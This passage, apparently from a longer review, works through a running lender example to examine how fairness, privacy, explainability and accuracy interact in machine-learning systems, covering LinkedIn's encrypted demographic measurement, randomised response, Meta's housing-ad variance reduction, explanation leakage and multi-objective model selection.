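3. The product team encrypts its own list of identities and results and sends that too. The fairness team adds its encryption to those identities. Because the order of encryption makes no difference, each person now has the same code in both tables. The fairness team matches the rows and deletes the codes.
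4. The fairness team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have identities attached. It multiplies each encrypted result by them and adds up the products. The encryption method allows this without revealing the results.
5. The fairness team multiplies the totals by a secret random number, and the product team decrypts them and divides one by the other.

For the lender, the two totals for group B would be 664 estimated approvals and 1,000 estimated members. If the secret number is 37, the product team sees 24,568 and 37,000. From these it can calculate the 66.4% approval rate, but not the original totals. No team sees a person's identity, estimated race and result together.

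Encryption adds almost no error. When Osoba and colleagues ran the system on artificial data with known answers, every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value. The guesses are much less certain. The system was also expensive to build, and testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by one party.

LinkedIn uses the system in production. Osoba and colleagues report two measurements. They compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else in a model that ranks members, and found no significant sign of unjustified ranking among the top six places. They also found no significant difference in quality between the six racial and ethnic groups in a model that recommends items.

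These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they sound. Uncertain guesses make real gaps look smaller, as in the lender's case, and the reported margins of error leave out this uncertainty. In the second measurement, LinkedIn would have flagged a problem only if the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a difference about 40% larger than a standard test does. Every group's score was also below 80% of the score for the full test population, probably because the measurement had to leave out members abroad and in some US states with strict privacy laws.

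### Asking a third party

Applicants can instead tell a trusted organisation their group, and the lender can send that organisation its decisions. The organisation reports only each group's approval rate. This avoids the error from guessing applicants' groups, but the organisation now holds a list of who belongs to which group. Airbnb uses an outside organisation to help measure disparities in how often hosts accept bookings, although the measurements rely on estimates of guests' demographics.

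Even the reported rates can reveal which group a person belongs to. Suppose the organisation tells the lender that its model approves 60.0% of group B. The lender changes one applicant's refusal to an approval and asks again. If the answer is now 60.1%, she belongs to group B. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) demonstrates an attack that reconstructs people's attributes from answers about a model's bias, and proposes adding differentially private noise to the answers. Encrypted systems need similar protection because their final statistics are still readable.

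At ε = 1, the noise in a single answer typically changes the count of group B's approvals by only about one person, or 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to blur the difference between 60.0% and 60.1%. But if the lender wants to test 100 versions of its model within the same total budget, simple accounting leaves ε = 0.01 for each answer, and the typical noise grows to about 100 people, or 10 percentage points.

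### Answers that are sometimes false

With randomised response, nobody has to hold the true answers. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives an example in which each person secretly flips a coin. On tails, they state their sex truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. On average, a quarter of people therefore give a false answer, and anyone can deny that their answer was true. If 45% of a large group answer "female", the true share must be about 40%, because truthful answers contribute half of that 40%, or 20%, and the second coin contributes the other 25%.

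This procedure has a privacy budget of about 1.1. At ε = 1 and with two groups, people answer truthfully with probability

p = exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1) = 73%.

Suppose the lender has a new model that approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. It asks all 10,000 applicants for their group in this way. About 731 members of group B answer "B", but so do about 2,420 members of group A, because group A is much larger. The approval rate is 75.4% among the 3,151 people who answer "B" and 79.2% among those who answer "A", so the measured gap is about 4 points when the true gap is 20.

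The lender can correct this because it knows how often people give false answers:

true number = (reported number − (1 − p) × N)/(2p − 1),

where N is the number of people asked. For group B this gives (3,151 − 2,689)/0.462 = 1,000 members. The same formula, applied only to the 7,800 people the model approves, gives 600 members of group B. The corrected approval rate is therefore 60%, and the full 20-point gap reappears.

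In practice, chance affects how many people give false answers, and the correction magnifies the effect. With 10,000 applicants, the estimated gap would usually fall between 17 and 23 points if the answers were true, but between 10 and 30 if they were randomised. The lender would need almost ten times as many applicants for randomised answers to match the precision of true ones.

The lender learns a little about each person. Someone who answers "B" has a 23% chance of belonging to group B, compared with 10% before she answered. If the lender asked her again every year and she used new random numbers each time, her answers would gradually reveal her group, so the lender should keep and reuse her first answer.

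Randomised answers also work in outside audits. *P2NIA* (2025) uses them to let an auditor estimate the size of each group without knowing anyone's true answer. LinkedIn randomises its survey responses before combining them with its guesses, but with ε = 4.5 and six categories, it leaves about 95% of them unchanged. LinkedIn relies mainly on encryption and deletion to protect the data.

### Meta's housing advertisements

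The best-documented attempt to act on such measurements came from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged in *United States v. Meta Platforms* that Meta's system for showing housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits. Meta settled, paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, and built a "Variance Reduction System".

While an advertisement runs, the system compares the people who see it with the people who could have seen it. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the potential audience and its share of the views. If men and women each make up half of the potential audience but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is (10 + 10)/2 = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reach the underrepresented group more often. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates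 race with BISG, adding noise for privacy.

The settlement set targets for the share of advertisements with variance below 10% and below 5%. In its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the consultancy Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met all the targets between May and August 2024. The table covers advertisements with at least 300 views.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
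| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied, so it could not check who had seen an advertisement. Using artificial data, it also found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate of race had to be before Meta used it. Meta required 50% certainty, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

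*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system applied and one without. The system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

Imana and colleagues also showed how Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. Suppose 600 women and 400 men each see a housing advertisement once. Meta could show it to 200 fewer women, or show it a second time to 200 of the men. Either way the variance drops to zero, but no additional man learns about the housing. They tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary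 for reducing the disparity. Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

### Objections to being classified

People in a disadvantaged group may have good reasons not to want a company to know or guess their group. A list made to detect discrimination could also be used to discriminate, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that such harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect. Deleting the data after each measurement, as LinkedIn does, addresses much of this concern, but it doesn't stop a company from later changing its policy and producing the same estimates for another purpose.

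Protecting individuals' privacy also does not protect their group's reputation. Even if the data is fully anonymous, the lender could publish that 40% of group B default, and other lenders or landlords could use that figure against every member. The lender can reduce this risk by reporting only the gap between groups in its own decisions and restricting who sees the rest.

Others object to the categories. The US standard that LinkedIn uses has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision adds one, which federal agencies must adopt by March 2029. In Europe, the relevant categories vary by country and may be Roma descent, religion or migration status. Osoba and colleagues doubt that a measurement is very useful if the people it describes do not agree on what the categories mean. LinkedIn also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members to make its test more sensitive,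 but an advantage for one of these groups could have hidden a disadvantage for another.

The usual reply is that real inequality follows racial categories even though the categories are artificial, and a company that refuses to measure it cannot find or correct it. LinkedIn adds that it only estimates probabilities and never assigns anyone to a single race. That avoids a definite wrong label, but LinkedIn still has not asked the member, and she cannot correct an estimate that exists only briefly in encrypted form. The case for measuring is also weaker when nobody has to act on the result. Article 4a allows a bank that uses someone else's model to collect sensitive data to look for bias, but does not require the bank to look for bias or correct it.

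Letting people decide whether to disclose their group respects the objection, but it can distort the result. Suppose half of group B declines to answer the lender's question, and the original model approves 70% of those who answer and 50% of those who don't. The lender then measures a gap of 8 points instead of 18. LinkedIn's survey has a similar weakness, since the members who answered differ measurably from those who did not. Guessing from names would fill in the missing answers, but it would classify people who chose not to answer.

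## How reviews propose to treat the four values together

A loan applicant who declines to state her demographic group protects her privacy but makes it harder for the lender to measure discrimination. Most research examines two values at a time, like privacy and fairness in this example. A lender that needs all four values also faces effects that appear only when three of them interact, and reviewers disagree about how to treat all four together.

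### Who bears the cost when three values meet

Explanations that show the most influential past cases can expose the people in those cases, some groups more than others. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 records at a time, using hospital records of diabetic patients and US census data on income. For each person in the training data, they checked whether the explanation of that person's case included their own record. The table gives averages over ten runs.

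| People | Share of records | Exposed when the explanation shows one record | Exposed when it shows five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Patients under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| African American patients | 19% | 36% | 66% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 33% | 70% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Black | 10% | 9% | 16% |
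| Under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

Small groups were mostly more exposed, though the figures for young children are rough because each training set contained only about four of them. The exceptions in the census data help explain why. Of the 2,510 people under 20, only three earned more than $50,000, and none of the three appeared in a training set. A model can predict the others' low incomes from their age, so no single record has much influence. Black people's incomes were also easier to predict, because only 12% had a high income, compared with 25% of everyone. A group's size therefore matters less than whether a person's outcome is unusual. As a dataset grows, the share of people exposed falls so slowly that the number exposed still rises.

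The lender could add noise to its explanations to protect privacy, but the noise distorts an explanation most when few records resemble the applicant's. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) add noise at each step of fitting a simple model around the applicant. They scale the noise to the largest effect one record can have, so its size doesn't depend on how many similar records there are. Suppose 900 past borrowers closely resemble an applicant in group A and 20 closely resemble one in group B. Noise equal to the effect of 10 records would be about 1% of the combined effect of the first applicant's similar records and 50% of the second's. The lender must either use more of its privacy budget on the second applicant or give her a worse explanation.

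Ferry and colleagues report that experiments with this method showed the problem in sparse regions of the data, which often correspond to underrepresented groups. Reusing earlier explanations to save privacy budget does little to help an applicant if few earlier applicants were similar.

Noise can also hide discrimination from an auditor. Quantitative Input Influence, another method that Ferry and colleagues describe, can measure how much an input such as postcode contributes to a gap between groups, but it adds noise to the result. In a group of 1,000, one person can shift the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, so at ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 1 point. In a group of 50, one person can shift it by 2 points, so the noise is typically about 20 points. If postcode added 11 points to the gap, an auditor could easily detect this in the group of 1,000, but it would be almost impossible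 to detect in the group of 50.

These effects compound one another. The model is more likely to be wrong about some people, so they have the most to gain from an explanation. They can also be the easiest to identify from that explanation, and their privacy can be the hardest to protect without making the explanation less useful.

### The case for mutual support

The 2023 integrative review of 42 earlier reviews gives the most optimistic account of combining the values. It concludes that more explainability, interpretability and privacy might all help increase fairness. It also says a system must be explainable to be interpretable, fair and private, and argues that a system cannot be fair if people do not understand it or have not consented to it.

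Explainability can help, but the claim that it is necessary is too strong for the measurable versions of fairness and privacy. An auditor who can see that a model relies on postcode can ask whether postcode stands in for race, and a developer who can read a model may notice that noise has distorted it. But the lender can check equal opportunity by counting decisions about people who later repaid, even if nobody understands its network. Differential privacy depends on how the lender trains the network, and it holds whether or not anyone can explain the outputs.

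The claim is easier to defend if fairness includes being able to challenge a decision. An applicant who doesn't know why a lender refused her can hardly point out a mistake, which is also why the CJEU read a right to an explanation into the GDPR. Under this definition, fair treatment requires an explanation even if the lender approves every group at the same rate.

The review compared the themes of other reviews and did not test any combination of methods, which limits what it can establish. Two fields can share an aim and still recommend methods that interfere with each other. For example, private training often makes it harder to serve small groups accurately. The review also warned that the strategies its sources mentioned most, such as transfer learning and federated learning, may fail to reflect real-world complexity. Its sources date from early 2023 or before, so it offers little guidance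 on current language models.

### A map of each pair

Ferry and colleagues give a more mixed account. They draw one diagram for each pair of values and place every finding according to whether it helps or harms each of the two. A condensed version looks like this:

| Pair | Examples of conflict | Examples of support |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and interpretability | Simple models can merge people who differ; explanations can hide discrimination | People can spot bias in a readable model; fairness constraints can reduce overfitting |
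| Fairness and privacy | Private training can cost small groups accuracy; fairness methods can expose them | Some tools for differential privacy also promote individual fairness |
| Interpretability and privacy | Explanations and readable models reveal training data | People can spot some leaks more easily in a readable model |

Differential privacy and individual fairness are linked by their definitions. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants receive similar scores, and differential privacy requires that similar datasets produce similar models. Researchers have therefore used a privacy tool, the exponential mechanism, to build an individually fair learning algorithm. However, neither property guarantees the other. A private model can still give two nearly identical applicants scores of 54% and 71%, because differential privacy limits the effect of one training record on the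 model and does not limit the difference between two applicants' scores.

In one study that Ferry and colleagues review, the privacy method k-anonymity and its refinements often made group fairness worse but tended to improve individual fairness. This may be because anonymisation replaces exact values with broad ranges. Two similar applicants then look identical to the model, but the ranges may fit one group better than the other.

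### Designing the methods together

Ferry and colleagues conclude that careful design can sometimes improve two values at once with little loss of accuracy, but that adding methods one after another without considering how they interact can make both values worse.

One method trains a private and fair version of logistic regression. The usual private approach writes the training objective as a polynomial, adds noise to its coefficients and finds the model that does best on the noisy version. A fairness penalty would also change some of those coefficients, so the method shifts the noise instead of adding a separate penalty. If the penalty would raise a coefficient from 4 to 5, the method adds noise centred on 1 instead of 0. The right shift depends on the training data, so the method uses a small part of its privacy budget to estimate it. In experiments, this gave developers more room to balance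 privacy, fairness and accuracy than adding the penalty and the noise separately.

Another method picks a fixed number of people at random from a list of scores, favouring higher scores in proportion to exp(ε × score/2). At ε = 10, an applicant who scores 90% is 2.7 times as likely to be picked in a given draw as one who scores 70%. At ε = 1, the ratio is only 1.1. The randomness makes the selection differentially private, and under some conditions the method also achieves equal opportunity. At ε = 1, though, the lender would have more defaults, because the selection would depend little on the model's scores.

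The order of the steps can matter too. In work on finding frequent patterns in data, researchers applied a privacy method first and then removed discriminatory patterns. The second step did not weaken the privacy guarantee, and doing both left the results only slightly less useful than protecting privacy alone. When they reversed the order, the privacy method sometimes brought discrimination back.

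The main weakness of the pairwise approach is that each of these designs reconciles only two values. A lender could use the first method to train a fair and private model, then publish explanations by example that reveal its borrowers' records. Ferry and colleagues cover some three-way effects, including the greater exposure of minorities through explanations, but they list that effect under fairness and interpretability, where a lender worried about privacy might not look. The maps are still useful as a list of things to test. Ferry and colleagues call for more research on how much a fairness method reduces privacy and how much an explanation leaks. Their survey mainly covers models that sort people into categories, and most of the literature it covers ends in early 2024, so a company using a language model would have to extend the maps itself.

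### Whether the conflict lies in the measures

*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) argues that part of the conflict between the values comes from the formulas researchers use to represent them. Differential privacy represents privacy, demographic parity represents fairness, and a SHAP value represents transparency. Researchers designed each formula separately and for use in any setting, so two formulas can conflict even when the values themselves do not.

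Public attitudes give some support to this view. Datta and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 64% of US adults were uncomfortable with outside research groups receiving their personal data to help improve society. Differential privacy does not address that concern, because it limits what a result reveals, not who holds the data. Datta and colleagues also cite a study in which people who better understood a fairness measure, particularly demographic parity, sometimes liked it less.

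As an alternative for privacy, they recommend contextual integrity, which defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Suppose a debt clinic sells its clients' files to the lender. The clients spoke to the clinic in confidence, so the sale violates their privacy even if the lender trains its model with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. If the lender refuses the files, it protects the clients without adding noise, and group B does not lose accuracy to private training. The conflict between differential privacy and fairness is real, but the lender does not need differential privacy to solve this problem.

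If a lender publishes a model trained on its borrowers' records, an attacker may learn who borrowed there, and a better description of the context won't prevent that. It also won't resolve the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds. That conflict reflects which real people are approved and refused, and those decisions would remain even if researchers abandoned the formulas.

In partial reply, Datta and colleagues object to the term "impossibility theorem" because it encourages developers to accept a bad situation as inevitable. They recommend substantive algorithmic fairness, which means first identifying the inequality, then looking for reforms that could reduce it, and only then asking whether an algorithm would help. If many people in group B default because their wages arrive irregularly, flexible payment dates might bring their repayment rate closer to group A's. The theorem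 would still hold, but the conflict it describes would be smaller.

This approach requires knowledge of each setting and the time to gather it. Datta and colleagues suggest that a company could employ someone to document information flows for each project. When they wrote, they found no real-world example of a rigorous assessment of this kind, so the benefits were untested. They also chose not to discuss accuracy, because they thought that treating ethics as requiring a loss of accuracy discourages developers from looking for better solutions. A lender still has to consider accuracy, since inaccurate decisions also harm applicants.

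The argument applies well to language models, for which Datta and colleagues considered privacy ill-defined. They cite a proposal that a model should reveal secrets only in the right contexts and to the right people. Green and colleagues later measured something close to this in tests of assistants.

### Values as demands for stability

Binkyte and colleagues treat each value as a demand for stability under some change, and they attribute conflicts between the values to clashes between these demands. Besides fairness, privacy and explainability, they consider robustness, which requires a model to keep working when the setting changes, for example at a new hospital. Maximizing accuracy on past data conflicts with this requirement because it favors using any pattern that helps prediction.

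They argue that the conflicts are worse than necessary because most methods apply the same constraints to every pattern. A penalty that stops predictions from varying with age also reduces a model's use of blood tests whose results change with age. They propose drawing a causal graph, in which arrows show what influences what. People then decide which routes from a protected attribute such as age to the outcome are acceptable, and the developer blocks only the others.

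The proposal's main evidence is a simulation in which a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 artificial patients, used 70% for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with five random starting points. Each patient had an age group (one of two), a hospital (one of three), a type of insurance (one of two) and a laboratory result. The records also contained an artefact that had no effect on readmission, such as a difference in how each hospital's equipment records images.

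Age affected readmission in three ways. Being in one age group raised the laboratory result by 0.8 on average, and each unit of that result added 1.5 to a total that determined readmission, so this route added 1.2. Age also added 0.2 to the total directly. It strongly influenced insurance type as well, and one type added 1.5. Binkyte and colleagues counted the laboratory route and differences in hospital policy as legitimate influences, and the other two age routes as unfair.

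They compared five methods:

| Method | What it does | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory result, insurance and artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all of these inputs | Less accurate, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises different average predictions for the two age groups | Strong fairness, but less accurate and more reliant on the artefact |
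| Partial causal knowledge | Drops age, then trains on several hospitals and on copies of patients with insurance redrawn as if they belonged to the other age group | Best on robustness, second overall |
| Full causal graph | Uses only the laboratory result and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fairness score measured how little a prediction changed when only the insurance type changed. For privacy, an attacker tried to infer a patient's insurance from the laboratory result and the model's prediction. The explainability score was the share of the variation in predictions that came from the laboratory result and the hospital. To test robustness, Binkyte and colleagues trained the models without the third hospital's data and measured their errors on it.

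### Why the causal model won

Much of the causal model's success follows from how the researchers set up the test. A model that never receives the insurance type cannot respond to a change in it, so its fairness score is automatically perfect. Its explainability score is also automatically perfect, because it uses only the two inputs that count as justified. Its predictions give the attacker almost no information about insurance beyond what the laboratory result already reveals. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the explainability measure favours their model by construction and that a sound test would need human participants.

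The causal model's lead in accuracy is more surprising, because insurance and age affect readmission in this artificial world, so a model that ignores them should lose some accuracy. But only the causal model received the identity of the hospital. The others had to infer it from the artefact, which averaged 0, 1.5 and 3 at the three hospitals, while the effects of the hospitals' policies were 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3. A simple weighted sum cannot turn a steadily rising artefact into effects that rise and then fall, so this difference in inputs may explain the lead. Binkyte and colleagues reply that a developer would know from the graph to include the hospital, but the comparison would be more convincing if all five methods had received it.

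The privacy baseline was also weak. Binkyte and colleagues scaled each input to a standard deviation of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the noise was larger than the normal variation between patients. They tested only an attack on insurance type, and they acknowledge that formal differential privacy might do better against membership inference.

Fairness and privacy also depended on the same input, insurance, so reducing the model's reliance on it improved both. Binkyte and colleagues argue that an advantage of the graph is that it shows a developer in advance that one change will serve both purposes. That seems right, and such a graph could help the lender if postcode both disadvantaged group B and revealed who belonged to it. The insurance example does not show that causal models resolve conflicts when the two values depend on different inputs.

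All of the results come from one simulation with fixed coefficients and a graph that the researchers wrote themselves. In lending, nobody knows the true graph. A lender that wrongly assumes postcode has no effect on repayment may discard useful information or block the wrong route. Binkyte and colleagues answer that partial knowledge can help. The fourth method in their simulation supports this, since it required only the knowledge that age was protected, that insurance was a proxy for age and that conditions varied between hospitals.

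People who agree on the graph may also disagree about which routes are acceptable. Suppose discrimination in hiring lowers group B's incomes, and lower incomes lead to more defaults. One person may consider income a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, while another may say that using it passes on the employers' discrimination. Binkyte and colleagues accept that causal models cannot settle this. They argue that using a graph at least requires the lender to state which effects it considers acceptable, whereas a general fairness penalty leaves that choice implicit.

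For language models, nobody can draw a complete graph, and one internal number may contribute to several concepts. Binkyte and colleagues therefore suggest less direct methods. A developer could swap "he" for "she" in requests for recommendation letters and train the model to give equivalent answers, or change the model's internal numbers to see which ones cause a biased output. Karvonen and Marks used something like the second method to edit hiring models and greatly reduced the gaps they measured, but they did not address privacy. The hospital simulation included no language model, so it provides little evidence about whether these methods would improve several values together.

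### Comparing models on several counts

A lender can choose a model without first resolving the conflicts between the values. It can train several candidates, measure each on every value and compare the results, an approach called multi-objective search. The lender might get the following figures, where the gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates among people who repay.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Privacy budget (ε) | Rules to read |
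|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85% | 10 points | No guarantee | Unreadable |
| Fairer network | 84% | 2 points | No guarantee | Unreadable |
| Private network | 82% | 14 points | 1 | Unreadable |
| Older private network | 81% | 15 points | 3 | Unreadable |
| Short rule list | 81% | 8 points | No guarantee | 3 |
| Private rule list | 79% | 9 points | 1 | 3 |
| Approve everyone | 78% | 0 points | 0 | 1 |

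No model is best in every column. The lender can discard the older private network, because the newer one is better in three columns and no worse in the fourth. The other six form a Pareto frontier, so the lender cannot switch from one to another without doing worse in at least one column. Approving everyone is also on the frontier, and is best in three of the four columns, so being on the frontier does not make a model a sensible choice.

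A lender can choose by giving each value a weight. If a point of gap matters as much as a point of accuracy, the fairer network scores 84 − 2 = 82 and the original scores 85 − 10 = 75. Approving everyone scores 78, which beats the original. If a point of gap matters more than three times as much as a point of accuracy, approving everyone wins. A weight that sounds reasonable can therefore lead to a choice the lender would never make deliberately.

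The lender could set limits instead. If it requires at least 80% accuracy, a gap of at most 10 points and a privacy budget of at most 1, no model in the table qualifies. The lender then has to relax a limit, collect more data or train other candidates. Setting limits makes the choice easier for outsiders to discuss, since most people can form an opinion about a maximum gap more easily than about a weight.

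Researchers have tested parts of this approach. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) lets stakeholders help choose the balance, and found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and privacy on all five of its standard datasets. Popoola and Sheppard list methods for balancing accuracy, fair decisions and similar explanations across groups. They regard the tension between fairness, accuracy and explainability as a structural "trilemma" that better engineering won't remove. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, makes a similar claim about privacy, usefulness and fairness. The lender's table has columns for all of these values. Each added value makes the search harder because it leaves more models on the frontier, so the lender can discard fewer.

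The frontier also depends on which models the lender trained, so a fair, private, readable and accurate model could exist even though none appears in the table. The measurements are uncertain too. With 600 repayers in group B, the true gap behind a measured 10 points could easily be anywhere from 7 to 13, so the table cannot establish that the short rule list is fairer than the original network. The comparison is still worth making because it can rule out clearly inferior models and show whether a large improvement in one value requires giving up only a little of another.

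Datta and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a table of measures leaves out anything nobody has measured. The lender could add columns for how well applicants understand their refusals or how much effort they would need to qualify, but it would have to collect that information from people.

A company can compare versions of a language model in the same way, even if it cannot retrain them. It could vary the instructions or the length of the reasoning and record each version's accuracy, gaps between groups and disclosures. A change may improve one measure of a value and worsen another measure of the same value. In Green and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning put more private facts into the reasoning traces but reduced inappropriate disclosures in the answers, so the company would need to record the two separately.

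### Recording the reasons for a choice

Under procedural guidance, organisations choose how to balance the values but are expected to explain their choice. In its risk management framework, NIST recognises that organisations may have to trade one value against another, for example when privacy methods reduce accuracy on sparse data. It asks them to make such decisions openly and justify them in the context of use. The European Commission's expert group on AI gave stricter advice in its 2019 ethics guidelines. It asked developers to document and keep reviewing their trade-offs, and said they should not proceed with a system in its current form if no acceptable trade-off exists.

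In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that engineering and policy simulations be assessed for fairness and privacy alongside explainability, with checks on subgroup effects and reviewers from several disciplines. Checking subgroups is especially important because the three-way effects fall mainly on people who barely affect an overall average.

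If the lender chose the fairer network, its record might read:

> We replaced our original network with one that makes about 100 more errors per 10,000 decisions but narrows the gap among people who repay from 10 points to 2. We rejected the short rule list because its gap was 8 points and the private network because its gap was 14. The new network therefore has no formal privacy guarantee, so we will test every six months whether outsiders can identify past borrowers from its answers and explanations, with separate results for each group. The head of lending approved this decision, and we will review it in a year.

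A regulator could check these figures and ask why the lender did not try a private version of the fairer network. Without the record, the regulator might not know that the lender had considered privacy.

However, a company can write a plausible justification for almost any choice, including one it made for other reasons. It may also be reluctant to keep an honest record, because a claimant could use a fairer model it had rejected as evidence against it. A regulator can reduce the first problem by requiring companies to set their limits before they see the results. The second is harder, though a court that followed Laufer and colleagues' advice would not treat a rejected model as proof of wrongdoing.

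Staff may also mean different things by the same words. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), a study of people who build AI systems, found that they defined values such as equity differently and linked them to different features and measures, such as skin tone. Putting one value into practice created conflicts with others and sometimes required a team to include further values. There were ready-made tools for interpretability, such as LIME, but no clear measure for avoiding harm. A written record could help if it defined each value in plain words before giving a number for it, but a team might still favour the values that are easiest to measure.

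This guidance is the easiest of the proposals to apply to language models because it does not depend on a particular formula or type of model. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds the model and another uses it. An employer that rents a language model can record how often the model recommends candidates from each group, but usually only the developer knows whose personal data it was trained on.
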